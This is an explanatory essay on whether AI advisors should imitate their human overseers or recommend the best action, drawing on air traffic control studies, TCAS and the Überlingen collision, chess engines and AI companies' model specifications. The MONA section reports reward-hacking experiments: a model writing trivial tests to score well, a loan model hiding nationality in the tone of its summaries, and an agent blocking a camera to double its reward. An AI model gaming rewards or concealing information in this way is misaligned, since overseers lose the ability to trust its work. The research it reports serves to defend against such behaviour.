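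Guleria tested what controllers thought of cloned advice. Controllers A and B each reviewed 100 conflicts and chose among their own earlier solution, their model's prediction and the other controller's solution. A, who had 23 years of experience, chose only the colleague's solution in 3% of cases. B, who had two years, did so in 32%, often because it involved a smaller detour. Guleria interprets B's choices in the other 68% as a preference for B's own style. But two of the three options were in that style, so someone choosing at random would have picked one of them 67% of the time. The experiment therefore provides evidence that one very experienced controller preferred familiar solutions, but no evidence that the other did.

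In a second test, six controllers other than A and B ranked three solutions to each conflict: the cloned one, the one with the least flying time and a compromise between them. They put the cloned solution first in 70 of 114 rankings and the fastest in 26. They told Guleria that the fastest solutions left too little separation and room for uncertainty. This supports the claim that experts notice things an optimiser's designers left out. It is weaker evidence that experts prefer familiar solutions, since the controllers had a good reason to reject the fastest one whoever had proposed it.

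### Errors, inconsistency and handovers

Automation based on controllers' strategies can be useful, contrary to the bluntest objection on Kirwan and Flynn's list, which is that it has no advantage over controllers. A controller watching a dozen aircraft can save time by approving a ready-made solution, and Guleria suggests that trainees could learn from a model of an expert. But these benefits are limited to doing the same work faster or teaching it to others, and they do not include finding a better solution than the expert would.

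A clone also copies mistakes, because the recordings do not show which decisions the expert later regretted. Controller B sometimes waited until about four minutes before the loss of separation and had to send an aircraft on a wide detour. A faithful model of B would do the same. Designers can remove the dangerous errors by checking each proposal separately, as Guleria's separation rule and Mallard's simulation do, but a check on separation will not catch a detour that is safe and needlessly long.

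The method also needs an expert with habits to copy. Earlier experiments found that controllers were consistent in broad strategy at best, and controller B looks inconsistent even in that. B moved the aircraft nearer the conflict point in 323 conflicts and the farther one in 248. Yet the model predicted B's choice of aircraft almost 93% of the time, so the choice evidently depended on circumstances that these totals don't show. With enough recordings, some apparent inconsistency may turn out to be predictable, but the rest is noise, and reproducing it would not help anyone.

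Individual styles cause more trouble when several people share the work. Westin notes that controllers often work in pairs, one handling the immediate traffic and one planning ahead, with frequent handovers between them. Each needs to know what the other will do, so training tries to make their styles more alike. Three of Guleria's controllers sometimes returned an aircraft to its route only after it had left their sector, which is acceptable if the next sector's controller agrees. An advisor tuned to one of those three would keep proposing solutions that the next sector's controller had to approve. A relief controller would also inherit a plan made to suit someone else.

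Matching the unit's shared practice instead of each person's style would make handovers easier and give the model more data, but the advice would again suit the average controller, as it did with CORA. The model for Guleria's pooled group predicted the wrong waypoint in nearly a quarter of cases, partly because its six members preferred different waypoints.

### Approval instead of imitation

The safety argument would matter even if overseers accepted every piece of advice. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, set out its basis in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Many researchers expect advanced AI to be goal-directed, meaning that it chooses the actions that best achieve some objective. If such systems are as capable as people and pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as human ones do. Designers would then have to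 specify the objective correctly in advance, because a capable system might satisfy a faulty one in ways nobody anticipated.

Christiano proposed judging the action instead. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), defined as how good the human operator would consider *a* after reflecting on it. A goal-directed air traffic system might search for any sequence of instructions that minimised total delay, whereas an approval-directed one would consider each possible instruction and choose the one it predicted the controller would rate most highly. The controller would only have to judge the next instruction, without evaluating every distant consequence or writing down a complete theory of good air traffic control.

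Requiring an advisor to propose actions its overseer would approve is less restrictive than requiring it to imitate the overseer. If a controller always sends aircraft A behind aircraft B, an imitator would propose the same. An approval-directed advisor could propose a 5-degree turn for both aircraft, provided the controller would rate that solution higher after thinking it over, even if the controller couldn't have found it. Guleria's controller B similarly chose a colleague's more efficient solutions over B's own. The safety argument is therefore no reason to copy an overseer's habits, and the finding that controllers accept their own solutions more often doesn't support that argument.

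Christiano's definition depends heavily on the words "after reflecting on it", because a controller with 15 seconds to answer may approve a solution that they would reject after a minute's thought. Christiano acknowledges that a formal version would need to define both the operator and reflection. In practice, a system can learn only from the judgements that people have time to make.

### MONA: training on approval given in advance

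Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that bring more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

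where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An early action therefore gets credit for everything it makes possible later, including cheating. MONA drops the later rewards and favours actions that maximise

r₁ + approval₁

where approval₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much this step will help with the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, and any planning ahead has to come through the overseer's judgement.

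Suppose turning aircraft A onto an odd heading would later hide a near miss from the software that scores separation. Ordinary training would reinforce the turn because it raises the final score. Under MONA, the turn gets no extra reward unless the overseer sees a reason for it. The method's main attraction is that this holds even if the overseer has never imagined the trick, whereas other defences depend on somebody noticing the bad behaviour and penalising it.

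Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks they designed to allow cheating. In each task, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the programming task, a language model wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem properly. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests that almost any code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA version wrote better code but earned less measured reward, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have picked the model that wrote worse code.

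In the loan task, a model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, and it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and its decisions did not change when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

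In the third task, a program had to push one box into a hole on a small grid, where a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in for double the reward. With MONA, the program pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a planning horizon at which it did so without cheating.

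These results show that the mechanism works where a known cheat needs at least two steps, but not how often such cheats arise in ordinary use. Both language tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers had to tell the model it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

The method also fails if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the advance judgement with a trial run. A fixed copy of the decision-maker read the summary, and the quality of its decision set the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary because this improved the copy's decision. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible before seeing how it turns out, whereas advisors are usually judged by their record.

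Overseers can make that judgement more or less strictly. At the strictest, they approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which comes close to imitation. Farquhar and colleagues generally prefer to have the overseer estimate how useful the step would be if the AI continued the task, since people can often see the point of a plan they could not have devised or carried out. An overseer could also delegate the estimate to a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. That would allow cleverer plans but weaken the protection. For example, traders in the loan task might spot the hidden nationality, correctly bet on a high score and so lead the overseer to reward the cheat.

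MONA does nothing to prevent cheating that takes a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right answers, and a chatbot could still flatter its user in a single reply. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and the MONA paper suggests that this will probably be a severe restriction for very capable systems. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model that had picked up a bad tendency elsewhere might keep it.

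The drawback of MONA is that the AI will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. In Go this would have been a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. Where the score is unreliable, a strange move that scores well may be a discovery or a way of gaming the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures they thought people could still detect and correct. They proposed it for systems so capable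 that people could no longer do this.

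## The case for recommending the best action

People who want an advisor to recommend the best action start from the fact that advice can improve a decision only by changing it. If an advisor offers the solution an overseer already had in mind, the overseer will do what they were going to do anyway, even if it was a bad idea. Proponents can accept that overseers will sometimes refuse a recommendation of the best action and still think it worth giving.

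### What a better solution is worth

Suppose an advisor finds a solution that is better than the overseer's own by an amount g, measured in miles, minutes or fuel. If the overseer accepts it, the decision improves by g. If the overseer rejects it and carries on as planned, the decision is no worse. The Shannon controllers in the MUFASA experiment accepted 56.6% of the solutions that differed from their own. At that rate, a better solution improves the decision by 0.566g on average. The overseer would accept solutions from a perfect copy more often, 75% of the time, but they wouldn't improve the decision, because the overseer would have chosen the same solutions anyway.

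In the crossing described earlier, suppose the controller would have sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. An advisor that instead proposes the small turn for both aircraft saves about 0.7 nautical miles when the controller accepts, or an average of about 0.4 per advisory when rejected advisories are included.

An advisor that copies the controller can still save them time and effort. It may also make a tired controller more consistent by proposing what they would do on a normal day, and it may build trust that makes them more willing to accept better advice later.

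The saved effort can go into the same calculation. Let s be the value of the effort that any accepted advisory saves, and d the cost of reading an advisory and then rejecting it. With MUFASA's acceptance rates, the two advisors are worth

- copy: 0.75s − 0.25d
- better solution: 0.566(g + s) − 0.434d

Recommending the better solution is preferable if 0.566g is greater than 0.184(s + d), so g only has to exceed about a third of s + d. The crossing might not meet this condition, because the better solution saves only 0.7 nautical miles, about five seconds of flying at 480 knots, and the controller has to instruct a second aircraft. The average saving of 10 minutes per flight credited to SMART, the FAA's planning system, would easily meet it.

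The acceptance rate is the least reliable number in this calculation because it comes from advice that was not better. Controllers might accept advice more often if they could see that it was an improvement, as when Guleria's controller B chose a colleague's smaller detour. But if the best solution looked strange or risky, they might accept it less often. The controllers who ranked Guleria's fastest solutions put them first only 23% of the time.

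Even at a 23% acceptance rate, though, advice that is really better (g > 0) does some good, as long as rejecting it does little harm. A lower acceptance rate makes the benefit smaller.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether statistical methods predict better than experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the statistical predictions did at least as well. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes clinical from mechanical prediction. In the clinical method, a person weighs the evidence informally, sometimes after discussing the case with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula or other fixed procedure turns the same kind of evidence into a prediction,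 such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, was the largest comparison of this kind. It covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinical predictions in 6% to 16%. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage whether the judges were experienced or inexperienced. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same data, while people, including air traffic controllers, often don't.

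On the strictest count, only eight of the 136 studies clearly favoured the experts. Grove and Meehl attribute these exceptions partly to chance and partly to the experts having more information than the formula.

This record gives some reason to expect that g is often positive, but it is limited evidence about advisors in three ways. In at least half of the studies the formula had no substantial advantage, so an advisor that copied the expert would have lost little. The studies also concern predictions, such as whether a patient will recover, which somebody can later check against what happened. Recommended actions can be harder to check, because two controllers can both keep A and B apart and still disagree about whose solution was better. Finally, in most of the studies the expert and the formula worked separately. An expert who receives the formula's answer and may reject it will get only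 part of the benefit.

### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

Within aviation, cockpit systems have gone furthest towards recommending the best action. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when the controller has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be dangerously close. If a collision seems possible, it gives the pilot a resolution advisory, such as to climb, descend or level off, regardless of how the pilot would have solved the problem. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate their advisories so that the aircraft don't manoeuvre into each other.

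On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled the conflict warning on his screen. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he didn't know what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

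The rules at the time did not make it clear enough which instruction took priority. Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AIRHILT*, as the industry did, that a TCAS advisory must always take precedence over a controller's clearance. BAZL, the Swiss aviation office, says in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must follow the system's messages immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control.

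The collision is weaker evidence for TCAS's judgement than this rule might suggest. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, but probably also if the Boeing's crew had ignored it and stayed level while the Tupolev descended. They collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. Part of the case for the rule is therefore that two crews with seconds to act need instructions from the same source, which doesn't apply to an air traffic controller choosing between two safe solutions.

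### Do pilots comply?

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, made before October 2020. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

The result depends heavily on how one scores a response. On the stricter method, pilots had correctly followed only 38% of advisories after eight seconds. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), called the trend alarming and pointed out that 34% of aircraft had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. But most of these pilots were probably not defying the system, since many were climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issued an advisory to level off, and they had not yet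 managed to do so. Among climbing aircraft with such an advisory, the share that counted as "opposite" fell from 42% after eight seconds to 14% after 16.

The second method allows for the pilot's reaction time and the limits on how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. By this measure, pilots followed 55% of advisories fully and 31% weakly. They overreacted to 4%, did not respond to 9%, and flew the opposite way in 1%. Airline crews followed 59% fully, compared with 40% for crews of business aircraft.

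Compliance was worst when TCAS told a pilot in level flight to climb or descend.

| Advisory | Aircraft's movement at the time | Cases | Followed fully | Followed weakly | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Climbing | 73 | 40% | 36% | 16% |
| Climb | Level | 22 | 9% | 18% | 68% |
| Climb | Descending | 53 | 25% | 58% | 15% |
| Descend | Climbing | 28 | 43% | 46% | 4% |
| Descend | Level | 16 | 0% | 44% | 56% |
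| Descend | Descending | 78 | 37% | 29% | 23% |

Only two of the 38 pilots in level flight followed the advisory fully, and 24 made no response that the radar could detect. Perhaps a pilot holding the assigned altitude sees no reason to leave it. But pilots who had to reverse direction usually made at least some response, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons.

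Ignoring TCAS appears to be dangerous. In the close encounters where TCAS issued a climb instruction, the aircraft passed an average of 625 feet apart vertically when the pilot complied and 297 feet apart when the pilot did not respond. The vertical gap was 24 feet in one encounter where the pilot did not respond. However, only two pilots in this comparison complied, and FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol acknowledged the study could not establish statistically how non-compliance affected safety.

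Pilots fully complied with compulsory TCAS instructions about as often as the Shannon controllers accepted optional advice. The two figures measure different things, and most of the other pilots partly complied. Still, making advice compulsory does not ensure that everyone follows it, so designers who aim for the best action also have to make people willing and able to carry it out.

### What AI companies ask of their models

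General-purpose AI models give advice on almost everything, usually to people who are free to ignore it. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes truthfulness about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

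OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override only with an explicit instruction, so that a model doesn't drift towards the user's opinion because of the mood of a conversation. The norms also include avoiding sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. An earlier version of the Spec, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*, compared the ideal model to "a firm sounding board". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the October text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

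Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, writing that Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". The company wants Claude to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, and to point out when a plan seems mistaken while respecting the person's right to decide.

Both companies therefore want an advisor to do more than repeat the user's own view, but neither wants the user to have to follow the advice. If a controller planned to send A behind B, a model that followed these rules would mention that a small turn for both aircraft is shorter, then help with the original plan if the controller still preferred it. OpenAI puts faithfulness to human intent first, so the best advice is what best serves the user's purposes within the company's limits, even if the model would choose differently by its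 own standard.

These are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledged in March that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. The company also changed the GPT-6 model in the free version of ChatGPT on the day of the October revision to make its replies less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

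### Whose criteria, and whose information?

The best action depends on how the designers define "best", so "optimal" advice meant different things at MAHALO's two sites. A solution can have a positive g on the designers' measure and a negative g on the controller's. More capable AI would not remove this difficulty. As OpenAI argues, intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but it cannot determine how to trade one value against another.

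This objection is a good reason to distrust the word "optimal", but it doesn't justify copying the overseer in every case. If one of two solutions is shorter, equally safe and no more work, the controller has little reason to prefer the other. The objection largely doesn't apply to collision avoidance, because there is no weighing of fuel against fairness when a collision is half a minute away.

An overseer may also know something that the advisor doesn't. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A controller might have heard over the radio that a passenger on aircraft A is seriously ill, which makes any detour for A a bad idea. Designers can anticipate some of these gaps. For example, Garib and colleagues note that TCAS does not issue resolution advisories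 at low altitude.

The broken leg is a convincing exception because the fact is certain and obviously matters. A feeling that a case is different is a much weaker reason to overrule a calculation. Extra information doesn't always help, either. In the meta-analysis, experts did relatively worse when they had material from interviews.

The most serious objection concerns the rule of compliance, because an overseer who must obey can no longer stop a bad advisory. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on the errors on each side. Suppose a fraction q of advisories would improve the outcome by g, while the rest would make it worse by an amount l. A free overseer refuses a fraction x of the good advisories and a fraction y of the bad ones. Compliance gives the better result on average if

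x·q·g > y·(1 − q)·l

An overseer who refuses some of the advice misses the benefit of any good advice they refuse but avoids the harm of any bad advice they refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of the advice is good and that the overseer refuses 10% of the good advice and half of the bad. Following all of the advice is then better unless a piece of bad advice does at least about 20 times as much harm as a piece of good advice does good.

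Good advice from TCAS can help as much as bad advice can harm, since either may decide whether two aircraft collide. The pilot also has very little time to tell good advice from bad. Even so, international procedures let a pilot disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. For the controller with A and B on the screen, a good advisory may save five seconds of flying, while a bad one could turn A towards a third aircraft. The controller also has several minutes to check. Requiring them to comply would be hard to defend, even if the advisor were right 99% of the time.

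## Proposals that combine the two

A designer can use different kinds of advice for different overseers and conflicts. An advisor could copy the overseer at first and propose better solutions later, or it could optimise within limits set by the overseer. It could also show which actions are safe without recommending any of them, or give whichever advice should lead to the best decision, given the overseer's likely response. The evidence for these ideas is uneven. Controllers in Maastricht already work with a display of safe actions, but copying first and improving later is still a hypothesis.

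### Match first, diverge later

After their 2015 follow-up to MUFASA, Westin and colleagues pointed out that controllers may not use any new tool until they trust it, and may not trust it until they have used it for a while. They suggested starting with advice that closely matches each controller's own solutions, then reducing the match as trust and use grow. The advisor would eventually act partly as a trainer, proposing better solutions than the controller used to choose.

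The matching phase has a cost, because copies of the controller's solutions don't improve any decisions. Suppose that after this phase controllers accept better solutions as often as the Shannon controllers accepted their own, which was 75% of the time instead of 56.6%. Let m be the share of all advisories that the matching phase uses up, and g the improvement from a better solution. Matching first beats giving the better advice from the start if

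(1 − m) × 0.75g > 0.566g

This requires m to be less than 1 − 0.566/0.75, or about 25%. Out of a thousand advisories, the advisor could use about 245 for copying before the lost improvements outweighed the gain. If acceptance of better advice rose only to 60%, the limit would be about 6%.

A gradual change lets the matching phase last twice as long. If the improvement on offer grows steadily from zero to g during the phase and controllers accept 75% of advisories throughout, only half of the phase's potential benefit is lost. Copying also saves the controller some effort, which raises the limit for an abrupt change to 0.245 × (1 + (s + d)/g), where s is the effort an accepted advisory saves and d is the effort of reading and rejecting one, as in the earlier calculation. If s + d equals g, copying can take up nearly half of all advisories. For a tool that stays in service for years, a few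 weeks of copying would fall within any of these limits, as long as the extra trust lasted.

The weak point is the assumption that acceptance will rise. None of the experiments with controllers has shown that trust built on familiar advice carries over to unfamiliar advice. MUFASA and its follow-up mixed the two kinds in the same session, so they couldn't have detected such an effect. The effect might even be the opposite, because a controller who has seen only familiar solutions for a month could reasonably take the first unfamiliar one for a fault.

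The rollout also raises an ethical problem, because it would deliberately use an effect Westin warns about, in which matching raises trust regardless of how well the system performs. During the matching phase, the controller learns that the advisor can reproduce familiar solutions, but learns very little about whether the optimiser that later takes over is any good. Westin also thinks inflated expectations could lead to a sharp loss of trust when the automation fails.

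Designers could tell controllers when the advice starts to change, which would be more honest but might reduce the acceptance they hope to gain. Nobody knows by how much, because the experimenters never told participants that some of the advice was their own. Westin suggests testing what happens when people do know. Trust matters less if the advisor succeeds as a trainer, because a controller who has learned to turn both aircraft slightly no longer needs an advisory to do it.

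### Limits that the overseer sets

In MAHALO, controllers tended to respond better to optimal advice when its target separation distance was close to the one they usually left. Westin and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid in which the advisor optimises but the controller can adjust some of its settings. They consider separation distance the most promising setting to start with, but they have not tested the idea.

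The crossing of aircraft A and B shows how this could work. An optimiser that may go down to the 5-mile minimum turns both aircraft by 5 degrees, which adds about 0.6 nautical miles in total. If the controller asks for 8 miles, it turns both by about 8 degrees and adds about 1.6. The wider margin therefore adds one extra mile of flying, which the advisor can display to the controller. Sending A behind B with the same 8-mile margin would take a turn of about 16 degrees and add 3.3 miles, so the controller still benefits from the optimiser's choice of manoeuvre.

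This approach needs one number from the overseer, whereas MAHALO's personal models needed far more recorded solutions than the researchers had. A controller who asked for 8 miles can also easily check whether the advisory provides it, but can't see whether a neural network has captured a personal style.

MAHALO offers only indirect support. In the 134-degree conflict in Sweden, with the full explanation on screen, the advised margin was 10.5 miles. Controllers whose usual margin was close to that typically reduced it by about 1.1 miles, while the others reduced it by about 3.2. An adjustable margin might have made many of these corrections unnecessary. But both groups reduced the margin, which suggests it was too large for almost everyone, so a smaller default could have helped as much as giving each controller a setting.

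A fixed number may also describe a controller's preference poorly. Westin cites research in which controllers aimed for different separation distances depending on their workload. They can let a situation develop and keep the detour short when traffic is light, but may prefer to act early and leave a wide margin when it is heavy, so that they can turn to the next problem. A setting chosen at the start of a shift could therefore be wrong an hour later. Controllers may also choose the setting poorly, since what they say they prefer can differ from what they do. In crowded airspace, a wide margin may rule out every solution, so designers have to decide in advance whether the advisor should then relax the limit or offer nothing.

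### Showing the safe options

In ecological interface design, the display shows the constraints on a situation, as in the solution space diagram, and the overseer chooses any action that satisfies them. Westin sees this as another way to accommodate individual styles, because people solve a conflict differently but face the same constraints. The system doesn't have to learn anyone's habits, and its designers don't have to decide when to interrupt with an advisory.

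A display of this kind is now in daily use, whereas MUFASA's and MAHALO's advisors never got beyond simulation. Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD) in March 2024. According to TU Delft (2024), the centre's previous software identified possible conflicts, but controllers had to work out the solutions unaided. LORD shows them which actions are safe and which are not, and they can customise it. The centre's own developers built it on research from Delft, and Clark Borst, one of the researchers behind the idea, says it helps controllers decide quickly and contributes to safety. This account comes from the developers and includes no figures on delays, workload or losses of separation.

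But an overseer who can see all the safe options may still choose a mediocre one. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, acknowledge that such displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often fail to lead controllers to the best solution. One display they discuss shows where an aircraft could safely detour through a single point before returning to its route. If several other aircraft are in the way, the best route may need two or three turns, which this display cannot represent. Habit can also lead to a mediocre choice. A controller who always sends aircraft A behind aircraft B will find a safe heading that does so and has no particular reason to look for a better one.

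The display can also influence the choice it is supposed to leave to controllers. Westin noticed that controllers using the solution space diagram sometimes picked headings close to the edge of the safe region. These headings saved distance but left less room for error, and the sharply drawn boundary may have encouraged controllers to choose them. Westin also thinks the approach works best when people have plenty of time to solve problems themselves, and expects controllers to have less time as automation takes over more of their work.

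Zou and colleagues try to keep the display's logic while adding an optimiser. Their algorithm lays a grid over the airspace, works out which points an aircraft can reach in a straight line without a conflict or too sharp a turn, and then repeats the calculation from those points. To avoid trying every combination, it uses A*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial route first, judging each one by the part already planned plus an estimate of the rest. The resulting route may have several turns but is as straight as the traffic allows.

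In tests on a Dutch sector with grid points 5 nautical miles apart, the best-performing version found a route in 3.69 milliseconds on average, fast enough for a controller to try alternatives and see the results immediately. A more thorough version finds the best or nearly best route more often but takes almost four times as long. Zou and colleagues also developed an extension that trades a shorter delay against wider separation, similar to the adjustable margin proposed after MAHALO.

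They designed the algorithm so that controllers could follow its reasoning on a familiar kind of display, but did not test whether controllers can. A display that highlights one route as the best is again giving an advisory, and the controller may reject that route for the same reasons as any other unfamiliar solution.

### Choosing advice for the joint result

An advisor that can estimate how likely the overseer is to accept each solution can use those estimates to choose which one to propose. In the crossing, proposing the small turn for both aircraft saves about 0.40 nautical miles on average once rejections are counted. Suppose another solution saves 0.6 miles when accepted, instead of 0.7, but looks familiar enough for the controller to accept it 75% of the time. Proposing that one saves 0.45 miles on average, so it is the better choice for the advisor even though it saves less when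 accepted.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built a related idea into the training of an AI model. In their setup, the person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the task alone. A correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −β, and solving the task alone costs λ in effort. If the person working alone is right with probability a, accepting an answer is worthwhile when the AI's confidence in it is at least

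a − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the person ignores the AI's answer, so its quality makes no difference. Standard training still rewards improvements to those answers, which sometimes worsens others that the person would have used. Bansal and colleagues instead trained models to maximise the expected score of the person and AI together. These models were typically somewhat less accurate on doubtful cases and produced more answers above the threshold.

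The researchers tested two types of model on six datasets. Two datasets were artificial. The other four were real, with two on credit risk, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. The expected joint score, which depends on how much confidence the model placed in the correct answer, rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. When the researchers instead scored the decisions by whether they were right, the joint score rose in only three comparisons, all on artificial data, and fell in all eight on real data. For the simpler model of hospital deaths, for example, the expected score rose from 0.69 to 0.76 while the actual score fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

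On one of the credit datasets, the new training produced a model that was never confident, so the person decided every case. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this may make sense, because the standard model's expected joint score was 0.487 and a person working alone would score 0.5. But when scored on actual outcomes, the person and the standard model together got about 0.575, so by that measure the new training removed useful advice.

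The researchers checked whether their training method had got stuck on poor solutions by searching exhaustively through simple models on reduced versions of the data. They found the same gap between expected and actual scores. One of their artificial examples shows that the most accurate advisor is not always the most useful, but this way of training a more useful one did not work on real decisions.

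The experiments also involved no people. The calculations assume an overseer who believes the AI's stated confidence and always acts on it rationally. Bansal and colleagues warn that relying on stated confidence in this way can be dangerous in practice, because a model may be confident and wrong when conditions change, and by then the person has stopped checking its confident answers.

### Chess engines for weaker partners

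Chess players who take a move from a strong engine often don't know how to follow it up. The best move for the engine may therefore be a bad recommendation for the player. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested whether engines could learn to allow for this. They used Leela, a very strong engine modelled on AlphaZero, and Maia, which imitates human players. In most of the tests, Maia played at the level of someone better than only about 20% of the players on a large chess website.

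Teams of one strong and one weak chess engine played each other in two formats. In the first, a coin toss before every move decided which partner would play it, and the partners could not consult. The second, called hand and brain, is closer to advice because the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move for it.

Hamade and colleagues built three engines to replace Leela as the strong partner. Paired with Maia, all three beat the team of Leela and Maia in both formats. The best engine in the coin-toss format scored 66.5%, counting a draw as half a win. It considered who might make the next two moves and what they would probably play. The best engine at hand and brain, which planned ahead using only Maia's predictions, scored 60%. Playing alone against Leela, the first of these two engines scored 14% and the second less than 1%.

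The winning engine in the coin-toss format made slightly worse moves than Leela but left its partner in positions that were easier to play. Each of its own moves reduced the team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Each of its partner's moves reduced that chance by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

Some of that difference came from the engines setting traps for the weak player on the other team rather than helping their own partner, and one of the three engines showed no immediate helping effect. In hand and brain, the most successful engine led its partner to play slightly worse moves than the partner would have chosen alone. It seems to have won by provoking bigger mistakes from its opponents. An air traffic controller has no opponent to trick, so the win rates overstate what these methods would do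 for an advisor.

Hamade and colleagues also tested an advisor that copies its overseer, by having Maia play both the weak and the strong partner in hand and brain, so that the two always agreed. This pair scored only 40% against Leela and Maia. Leela's choices sometimes confused Maia, but its corrections helped more than the confusion hurt. The engines that did best fell between these two extremes, because they took account of what the weak partner would have done but departed from it.

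These engines need a reasonably good model of their partner. When the look-ahead engine was paired with imitations of 23 individual human players, it relied on a general model of players at a similar level. It still won clearly with 18 of them, but its median score dropped to 53.3%. Engines designed for Maia lost when paired with a weak partner that was as strong as Maia but played in a very different, less human style. An advisor may therefore need to know more about its overseer than their skill level. All the partners were programs, so these results don't show whether people would benefit.

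### Explaining why the advice differs

A model of the overseer can also help explain advice that differs from what the overseer would have done. Westin notes that a system that can work out a controller's preferred solution could also evaluate it and explain why another would be better. The MAHALO team also named this as a next step. Its own explanations had, if anything, reduced agreement with the advice.

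In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 628 members of the public. The participants chose the most suitable of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed reasons why the AI's suggestion, pilates, would suit her. A contrastive explanation began with resistance training, the answer many people would give, and explained that it might build muscle better but that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

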